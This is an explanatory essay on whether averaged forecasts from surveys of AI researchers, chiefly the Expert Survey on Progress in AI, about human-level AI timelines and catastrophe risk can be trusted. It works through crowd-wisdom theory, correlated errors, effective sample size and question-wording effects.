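# Do aggregated expert surveys on AI risk meet the conditions for crowd wisdom?

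## The surveys and the inference drawn from them

Several research groups have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about when machines will be able to do everything people can do, and how likely that is to end in catastrophe. Each respondent gives a date or a probability, and the organisers combine the replies into a single number or curve, called the aggregate. Journalists and policy writers often quote the aggregate as an estimate of what will happen. In doing so they rely on the idea, popularised by James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, that the average of many rough guesses can be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. This is true only under certain conditions, and whether the AI surveys meet them depends on who the respondents are, what they know and how the organisers word the questions.

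The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

### How ESPAI works

The 2023 round is the latest with published results. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. In October 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with a working address. The 2022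 round had gone to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML alone, and 738 took part. Publication is a crude but public test of expertise, and using it keeps the organisers from hand-picking the experts. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to give people with strong views on the dangers less reason to join or stay away.

Respondents forecast when machines would overtake people, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human matters in itself, such as jury service. The HLMI question has the added assumption that science continues without major disruption.

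Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire, because most questions go to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents. In 2023, the HLMI forecast was based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774. Each person also judged four of 39 narrower tasks, ranging from folding laundry to building a payment website. Respondents are also randomly assigned to one of two question formats. In the fixed-years format, half of them state the probability that a milestone will be feasible within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, the other half state how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

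Random assignment makes the count for any one question look small, and some readers have wrongly concluded that most respondents skipped the questions on extinction. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Random assignment also makes each subgroup a fair sample of all the respondents, so if two subgroups answer two wordings of one question very differently, the difference comes from the wording. ESPAI is therefore also an experiment on its own questions, and it provides much of the evidence against reading its aggregates literally.

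All respondents answer one question that covers catastrophe. They suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each person also receives one of three questions that name extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, 1,321 people received the most general of these questions, and about 660 received each of the two narrower ones.

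### The 2023 results

The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast had put the 50% date at 2060. The newer forecast put the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, nearly seventy years after the date for HLMI, although the two definitions describe almost the same state of the world.

For the "extremely bad" outcome, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. A minority of very high answers raises the mean without moving the median. The gap is larger for the general extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question, gives the researchers' median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. Both figures come from the same 1,321 replies, so a writer could accurately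 report either one.

Opinions were more mixed than either figure shows, even within one person's answers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Among all respondents, 38% put it at 10% or more.

The 5% from the five-outcome question is the probability of an extremely bad result *given that* HLMI exists at some point. People tend to omit this condition when they quote the figure. Someone who answers 5% but thinks there is only an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist is committed to a 4% chance of an extremely bad result from HLMI (0.8 × 5%). The three direct questions do not assume that HLMI will exist.

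The latest published ESPAI results show what researchers thought in October 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and in October 2025 still described its results as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a betting market on Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed the market's deadline because the results were not out, and none had appeared by early December 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of AI systems with those of human experts, and still used the 2023 sample for the experts.

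### Earlier surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, before the first ESPAI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the date for human-level AI that Bostrom later cited. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning authors the five-outcome question in 2019. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The table compares these surveys with the first two rounds of ESPAI. All the surveys in the table closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

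| Survey (history) | Year | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI experts | Median expert expected human-level AI around 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI, first round | 2016 | Authors at leading AI venues | 50% chance of HLMI by 2061; median 5% for "extremely bad" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML | Median 2% for "extremely bad" |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war |
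| ESPAI, second round | 2022 | 738 authors from NeurIPS and ICML | 50% chance of HLMI by 2060; median 5% for "extremely bad" |

Zhang and colleagues drew their sample from the same two conferences as the 2022 ESPAI and used the same five outcomes, but their median was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI. The sequence of medians across the surveys, 5%, 2%, 5%, looks more like measurement noise than researchers growing calmer and then more worried again. When most people answer in round numbers, a modest change in who replies can move the median from one round number to the next. The NLP survey can't be compared with these figures because it asked respondents whether they agreed that a catastrophe was "plausible", and someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed.

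### Three uses of one number

People quote "5%" for different purposes, and the purposes do not all demand the same evidence.

One way to read the figure is as a report of opinion. It then means that the middle respondent, among AI authors who took part in October 2023, wrote down 5%. For that to represent the field fairly, the respondents must resemble the people who did not reply, and they must have understood the question, but their forecasts do not have to be accurate. A team at University College London took this view of its own survey, which asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. The value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power", the team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but in showing how those closest to the technology perceive its risks. Some survey results can only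 be reports of opinion, because they record preferences, which later events cannot prove right or wrong. For example, more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

The margins of error reported with survey results also describe how precisely a survey has measured average opinion. The 95% confidence band around the HLMI curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and not any convergence of views. A million more replies would make the band very narrow but might leave the 2047 estimate just as far from the right date. The Manifold market likewise pays out on the median respondent's answer in the 2024 survey, regardless of how large the danger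 turns out to be.

A second use of the surveys is to justify closer investigation of the risk. AI Impacts argues that people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to feel reassured. The survey refutes that assumption and so, in AI Impacts' words, "makes a case for serious investigation of the concern". This argument is robust because it requires only that many knowledgeable people sincerely believe the risk is more than negligible. It would still hold if the true figure were 1% or 20%.

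Policy writers use the surveys in roughly this way, though they sometimes claim more than the figures support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. As evidence, it cites the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, along with public warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies. But 38% is a minority. The 58% who gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance would have been better evidence, though that is still some way short of a consensus.

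The remaining use treats the aggregate as an estimate of the risk itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that after Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of the 2023 results that January, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. VentureBeat ran a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. Such headlines begin as reports of opinion, but most readers will remember the percentage and forget whose estimate it was. Accuracy matters a great deal for this use because a government that weighs the cost of a safety rule against the harm it might prevent multiplies that harm by its probability. If it uses 5% when the true probability is 0.5%, it overestimates the rule's benefit by a factor of ten.

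Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, attach caveats to this use. They write in their introduction that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though they can supply "one important piece of the puzzle". AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates" and to do more dedicated analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

### The argument for treating the aggregate as an estimate

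Writers who do treat it as an estimate seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The respondents are informed about the thing they are forecasting.
2. Averaging cancels the errors of individuals, provided that their errors do not move together, that they hold different information, and that the question does not push them all in the same direction.
3. The surveys meet those conditions.
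4. Therefore the aggregate is a good estimate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

The easiest part to defend, up to a point, is that AI researchers are informed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes their direct knowledge of technical progress as the main strength of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues agree, but add that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape the technology. Knowing how to train a neural network helps in predicting when machines will write good software, but helps less in predicting whether governments would react in time to a dangerous system, and the probability of extinction depends on both. Forecasting researchers also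 study superforecasters, who are selected for their excellent records on resolved forecasting questions, but ESPAI does not select its respondents on that basis.

This is also why a survey can be an accurate record of what a profession believes but a poor estimate of the risk, or the reverse. Even if a survey recorded the beliefs of every AI researcher perfectly, they might all be wrong. A small panel of superforecasters could come closer to the truth, although it represents no profession.

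The claim about averaging is statistically sound, but it applies only to errors that vary from one respondent to the next. If one researcher guesses too high because of a lucky year in the laboratory and another guesses too low because of a failed project, their errors offset each other. Such errors cancel more completely as the number of respondents grows. But if everyone has read the same alarming or reassuring news, or if everyone asked for a percentage writes 5 to mean "small but not zero", every reply contains the same error and averaging does not reduce it.

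So a crowd's size does not show that its answer is right, and different crowds give different answers to this question. AI researchers gave a median of 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a figure of 10% from 241 AI models from 33 developers, which were given ESPAI's wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before the discussion. The paper notes that the audience had chosen to attend, that the surveys differed somewhat in wording and answer format, and that AI had advanced for more than two years between them. Even so, these figures cannot all be good estimates of the same risk, and averaging within each group did not make them agree.

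The inference therefore depends on whether the surveys meet the conditions, and there are specific reasons to doubt that they do. The 2026 review of forecasting methods lists two. People who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented, and changes in wording substantially change the results. Grace and colleagues themselves treat the wording effects as evidence that even the aggregate answer to a given question is not an accurate guide. They also note that respondents disagree widely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If forecasts of one event range from a decade to several centuries, most of them must be badly wrong, but scattered errors are the kind that averaging removes. AI Impacts also points out that the spread shows the experts are individually inaccurate but leaves open whether their combined judgement is any good.

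AI Impacts argues for a more modest conclusion, that policy is always a bet on some guess about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. That seems right, and it requires the conditions for crowd wisdom to hold only roughly. But an aggregate could be better than an official's guess and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Grace and colleagues cite Surowiecki for the stronger claim that a large set of noisy predictions may average out to something relatively accurate, but they leave open how informative their own averages are.

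## When an average of many judgements is accurate

The standard example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8%.

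Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and that the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of the 787 guesses, which Galton supplied only after a reader of the journal asked about it, was also 1,197, so it had no error. The individual guesses were much less accurate, with a quarter at 1,162 pounds or less and a quarter at 1,236 or more.

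Galton thought the circumstances had helped, because the fee kept jokers away, the prize gave people a reason to try, and no speaker had swayed them beforehand. Some competitors were butchers and farmers experienced at judging cattle. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that this made it a crowd of experts and no test of popular judgement. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses looked like those of amateurs. He admitted he had no facts to settle the matter, because the cards did not record occupations.

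Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) names four conditions for a wise crowd. The first is diversity of opinion, meaning that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts. The second is independence, meaning that people's opinions are not determined by those of others. The third is decentralisation, which lets people specialise and draw on local knowledge. The fourth is aggregation, a mechanism for turning private judgements into a collective one. Surowiecki argues that every guess consists of information and error, and that averaging cancels the errors and leaves the information. This works only if the guesses contain some information. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, stock market investors marked down the company at fault within the hour. A crowd of children trading the same shares would probably not have identified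 it.

That explanation leaves out the errors that people share. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) distinguish random error, which averaging reduces, from constant bias, a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. People can think independently and know different things but still all err in the same direction, so the average can be wrong even when Surowiecki's four conditions hold.

### Three meanings of a "wise" crowd

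Researchers also disagree about what a crowd must achieve to count as wise, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out. Three meanings of "wise" matter for the AI surveys.

The least demanding standard for crowd wisdom is that the crowd does better than its average member. For example, *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober et al., 2014) defines a crowd as wise if a simple or weighted average of its members' judgements has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of a randomly chosen member. A crowd can easily meet this standard and still be far from the truth.

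Most readers of a headline about AI risk take crowd wisdom in a stronger sense, that the crowd's answer is close to the truth. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* reports three experiments in which people guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd's mean was wrong by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4% respectively. An error of 28% could be disastrous for a builder, but it would hardly matter in an estimate of extinction risk, where people disagree by a factor of ten.

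The third meaning is that the crowd does better than whatever else a decision-maker could consult. The best individual guesses in those three experiments were wrong by only 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%, so somebody beat the crowd every time, but nobody could have identified those people beforehand. Surowiecki argues that the people who beat the group in experiments like these change from one round to the next, and *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that people who try to pick out the expert often go by poor clues, such as who is confident or talkative. AI Impacts relies on this third meaning when it defends its surveys as better than an official's unstated guess, and that defence can succeed even if the aggregate is some way from the truth.

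"Crowd wisdom" can mean that an average is more accurate than a typical individual, or that the average is close to the truth. Arguments about the surveys go wrong when they start with one meaning and end with the other. There is excellent evidence for the first, but it can't show that a particular average is close to the truth, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual judgements, however wrong those judgements are.

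### What averaging guarantees

Call the truth T, any one guess x, and the mean of all the guesses m. The error of a guess is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T)

Now take the average over all the guesses. The last term vanishes, because the distances above the mean and the distances below it add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

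(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

The left-hand side is the squared error of the mean. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is the variance of their guesses, which measures how much they disagree. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

The squared error of a crowd's mean judgement equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their judgements. Because variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever any two members disagree. This is true of any crowd, even one whose members are ignorant, have copied from each other or are lying.

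In Galton's contest the standard deviation of the guesses, which is the square root of the variance, was 61.9 pounds. The mean happened to equal the truth, so the individuals' average squared error and the variance were both about 3,830, and subtracting one from the other leaves zero. The result can be very different in other cases. Suppose that an AI milestone is 40 years away and four people guess 20, 30, 50 and 60 years, but a common influence, such as a discouraging article they have all read, then adds 30 years to every guess.

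| | Guesses (years) | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 40 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Shared error of 30 | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 70 | 1,150 | 250 | 900 |

The second crowd still does better than its average member, since its mean has a squared error of 900 and its members' squared errors average 1,150. But its mean is 30 years out, and the people who guessed 50 and 60 were both closer. The variance is 250 in both rows, so someone who saw only the guesses could not tell which crowd was accurate.

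Readers of the AI surveys can calculate only the variance of the forecasts, because the milestone has not arrived and so neither the individuals' average squared error nor the squared error of the mean is known. The individuals' average squared error must be at least as large as the variance, so wide disagreement proves that many respondents are badly wrong, but the variance doesn't limit how wrong the mean could be.

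The identity subtracts the variance from the individuals' average error, but more disagreement doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate, because a change that increases the variance will usually increase the average error too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this argument against people who sometimes take the identity as a reason to want more disagreement. It attributes that reading to the social scientist Scott Page and calls it a basic mathematical error. If a guess of 100 replaces the guess of 60 in the first row of the table, the variance rises from 250 to 950, but the average squared error rises from 250 to 1,050, and the mean, which was exactly right, is now ten years off. Disagreement helps when it comes from errors in opposite directions.

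The identity also holds for probabilities. Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives the identity for a yes-or-no question, which is the same equation with the outcome in place of T.

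Suppose four people put the chance of a disaster at 2%, 5%, 5% and 28%, so that their mean is 10%. If the disaster does not happen, their average Brier score is 0.021, the variance is 0.011 and the mean scores 0.010. If it does happen, their average score is 0.821, the variance is again 0.011 and the mean scores 0.810. Averaging improves on the typical member's score by 0.011 in both cases, but the crowd's forecast is very good in the first case and very bad in the second. The spread of the forecasts does not indicate which case will occur.

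Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that other scoring rules have identities of the same form, though each rule needs its own way of averaging, which for squared error is the ordinary mean. The guarantee does not apply to the median, the figure used in most headlines about extinction. If the truth is 30 and three people guess 0, 0 and 30, the median is 0 and its squared error is 900, while the average of the three people's squared errors is 600.

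### How many independent judgements a large sample is worth

The invented crowd had one fixed error in common. In practice, each person's error is partly shared with others and partly their own. Statisticians measure how much is shared with a correlation, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, knowing how far one person missed doesn't help predict how far another did. If ρ is 1, everyone misses by the same amount.

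Suppose that n people's errors all have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second part in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays where it is. An average of k independent errors would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the number of independent judgements that the crowd is worth:

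effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the crowd. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve judges whose training is so similar that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their verdicts reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

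The table applies the formula to the 2,778 people who took part in the 2023 ESPAI and, for comparison, to a survey of 100.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 100 respondents are worth | 2,778 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice when comparing two respondents, yet it reduces 2,778 people to the equivalent of 97 independent ones. At 0.1, increasing the sample from 100 to 2,778 adds less than one independent judgement. The survey's growth from 738 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023 would have raised the effective number from 9.9 to 10.0. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also finds, in a more general model, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits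 on its precision "tend to be remarkably low".

The formula also shows why a narrow margin of error is weak evidence of accuracy. If the forecasters' errors were uncorrelated, the average of 2,778 forecasts would have about one fiftieth of the typical error of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.1, it would have about a third. Researchers usually calculate a margin of error from the spread of the answers, which reflects only the part of the error that differs between people. The shared part moves all the answers together, so it doesn't change the spread. Estimating ρ requires checking, on many questions with known answers, whether people missed in the same direction each time.

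Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. When a model answered one question many times, its answers scattered independently around a centre, as the usual argument for averaging requires. But the centre was usually wrong, and this accounted for about 91% of the variance in the errors. Combining thirty answers from a model therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case. If the answers had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Repeated answers from one model are far more alike than the opinions of two researchers, so the 91% figure can't be assumed to hold for people. The experiment does show that respondents can answer independently, without communicating, and still have nearly all their error in common.

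If forecasters' errors overlap, adding someone who thinks differently may be more useful than adding another good forecaster. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, looking for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five AI models. Scores ran from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out of the team lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The test was small, and the researchers trust the ranking more than the exact figures. Still, it suggests that an organiser who wants a more accurate aggregate should look for people whose mistakes are likely to differ from existing respondents', even if they know a little less.

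### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed when a group is likely to decide a yes-or-no question correctly by majority vote. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes this jury theorem as an early formal statement of the idea that Galton's ox later illustrated.

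If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it more likely to be wrong.

Independence matters as much as competence. If all 101 voters take their view from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, no better than a single voter. Real groups tend to fall between that and full independence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of combining human and machine decisions, explains that even people who decide separately often rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. Contact between them can increase the overlap.

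Some survey results on AI risk are votes of this sort. For example, 36% of language researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Condorcet's theorem would imply that the other 64% are probably right only if the typical researcher were more likely than not to judge the question correctly. Unlike weather forecasters, who have seen thousands of days turn out wet or dry, researchers have no track record that could show this, because nobody has seen a case of HLMI.

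### When everyone errs on the same side

Averaging two estimates reduces error when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the truth is 40, guesses of 30 and 60 are off by 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but their mean is 45, which is off by only 5. Guesses of 50 and 60 are also off by 10 and 20, but both are too high, so their mean of 55 is off by 15, the same as their average error. Larrick and Soll found that people often assume averaging two opinions can only produce average accuracy.

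Everyday estimates fall on both sides of the correct answer, which is called bracketing, often enough to make small crowds useful. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll describes an experiment in which the correct answer was $69. One person picked at random was wrong by $45 on average, while the average of two people's estimates was wrong by $35 and that of three by $30. Each additional person reduced the error by less than the one before.

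Respondents' errors probably cancel more in forecasts of when HLMI will arrive than in estimates of a small probability. Arrival forecasts range from a few years to several centuries, so unless the truth lies at one extreme, some respondents will be too early and others too late, and their errors can at least partly cancel. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, however, a respondent can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by as many as 99. Suppose that 95 people out of 100 answer exactly 1% and the other five, through carelessness or alarm, answer 50%. The mean is then 3.45%, and to bring it back to 1%, five of the others would have to answer −48%, which is impossible. The mean can be too high in this way even if the respondents have not influenced each other, which is one reason why it matters so much how the answers to the extinction questions are combined.

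People can also err in the same direction because they share an intuition. Surowiecki's examples of wise crowds included people who bet on American football. A bookmaker gives the weaker team an imaginary head start, called the point spread, so a bet on the favourite pays out only if the favourite wins by more than the spread. The spread moves as bets come in, and Surowiecki presented the final spread as a collective forecast that even well-informed gamblers struggle to beat.

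Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, tested such a crowd over a whole National Football League season. Fans wagered more than $20,000 on games whose point spreads were set against the favourites, which made the underdogs the better bet. The crowd still chose the favourites more often, even when the fans knew that the spreads were unfair to them. A plausible reason is that fans first think about which team will win and then adjust too little for the spread. Since most of the fans shared this bias, a larger crowd would have been more likely to choose wrongly, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

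The fans had money at stake and learned the score every week, but their bias grew during the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans interpreted their successes and failures in ways that reinforced intuitive choices. AI researchers are paid $50 for the survey whether or not they are right, and will wait years or decades to find out, so there is little reason to expect experience to correct an intuition they share. The form of the question also mattered. When similar fans estimated how many points one team would win by in the same games, instead of choosing a side against the spread, their predictions were unbiased and the crowd was wiser. The ESPAI asks for years and percentages, which is closer to estimating a margin than to choosing a side, but football fans had the advantage of having seen enough final scores to have a sense of what a normal margin is.

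Davis-Stober and colleagues later re-analysed the football data and found that this inaccurate crowd was still wise by their own definition, because it beat a randomly chosen member. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since Simmons and colleagues had asked whether the crowd was right. A survey of AI researchers could easily be inaccurate too and still beat a randomly chosen respondent.

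### Three tests for the surveys

The mean of any survey is at least as accurate as its average respondent, so this doesn't need to be tested. For an aggregate to be close to the truth, the survey has to meet three conditions.

Respondents' errors must be only weakly correlated. By the formula for the effective number, the 2,778 people in the ESPAI would be equivalent to 100 independent forecasters only if the correlation between their errors were just under 0.01. People come to share errors by talking to each other, but also by having the same teachers, reading the same papers or feeling the same intuition.

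The respondents must also have different information that is relevant to the question. Independence alone isn't enough, because if 2,778 people picked percentages at random between 0 and 100, their errors would be uncorrelated but their mean would be very close to 50%, whatever the question was. Researchers who work on robots and researchers who work on language may well know different things about how soon machines could take over various jobs, though probably not about how governments would react.

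Finally, the question must not push everyone's answers in the same direction. This condition is not on Surowiecki's list, and it mattered little in the ox contest because a weight in pounds leaves little room for interpretation. It is also the easiest of the three to test, since randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, as in the ESPAI, can reveal a distortion long before the event. If two wordings with the same meaning produce different aggregates, at least one must be wrong by half the gap or more. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 ESPAI are 69 years apart, so to the extent that the two terms describe the same thing, one of those dates is off by at least 34 years.

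## Independence of the respondents' errors

Everyone invited to take the 2023 ESPAI received a private link by email, and nobody saw anyone else's answers. The respondents were therefore independent in the everyday sense that no answer influenced another. But averaging requires the stricter condition that their errors are uncorrelated, and even people who have never met can easily make correlated errors.

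### Answering alone and erring independently

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates causal independence, where nobody's vote affects anybody else's, from probabilistic independence, where the votes are uncorrelated. A secret ballot secures causal independence but doesn't guarantee that the votes are uncorrelated, because they usually have common causes. Jurors have heard the same witnesses, they use the same concepts and methods, and they may be sitting in the same hot, noisy room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

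Some correlation between opinions is harmless. Two competent jurors will tend to agree because both are responding to whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, therefore consider whether opinions remain correlated once the truth is held fixed. They imagine an innocent defendant and jurors who see more good in people when the sun shines. One juror's vote to acquit is then a sign of good weather, which makes other votes to acquit more likely, even if the jurors never speak. The votes become independent only when the weather and every other common cause are also held fixed. The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates, including dates and percentages.

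AI researchers read the same papers, learned the same methods and follow the same news, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the published trends understate how fast the technology will improve, everyone who extrapolates from them will give a date that is too late, even if they never discuss their forecasts with each other. The ESPAI also selects for a common background, because it invites only people who have published at a handful of leading venues.

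Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's conclusion that very large majorities are almost certain to be right with a more modest one, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Suppose the evidence everyone relies on points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each voter then has a 60% chance of being right. The other 30% of the time, the evidence is misleading and each voter has only a 40% chance. A single voter is right 54% of the time. A very large majority is right 70% of the time, as often as the evidence is good. Adding more voters can't improve on that, even though the correlation between any two voters' being right is only about 0.03.

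### When people see each other's answers

Conversation can make people's errors more alike than common causes alone would. Experiments disagree about how much harm this does.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

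Students' estimates converged when they saw other people's, but the group's error fell only slightly, and for a reason peculiar to these questions. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones had pulled the average above the correct answer, so seeing the average led students to raise their guesses towards the truth.

The individual students became more accurate on average as their answers grew less diverse. This follows from the identity for squared error, because the variance fell while the crowd's error stayed about the same. The loss of diversity instead harms outsiders who consult the group. After the students had seen each other's answers, the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of their narrowed range, and they felt more confident. A government taking advice from such a group would see confident experts who agreed, and could not tell that they agreed because they had copied each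 other.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that social influence could make a group's mean answer more accurate. They placed people in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants then revised their answers twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. In decentralised networks, where everyone had four links, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and it fell in 12 of 13 trials. In control groups, who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, it fell from 0.69 to 0.68.

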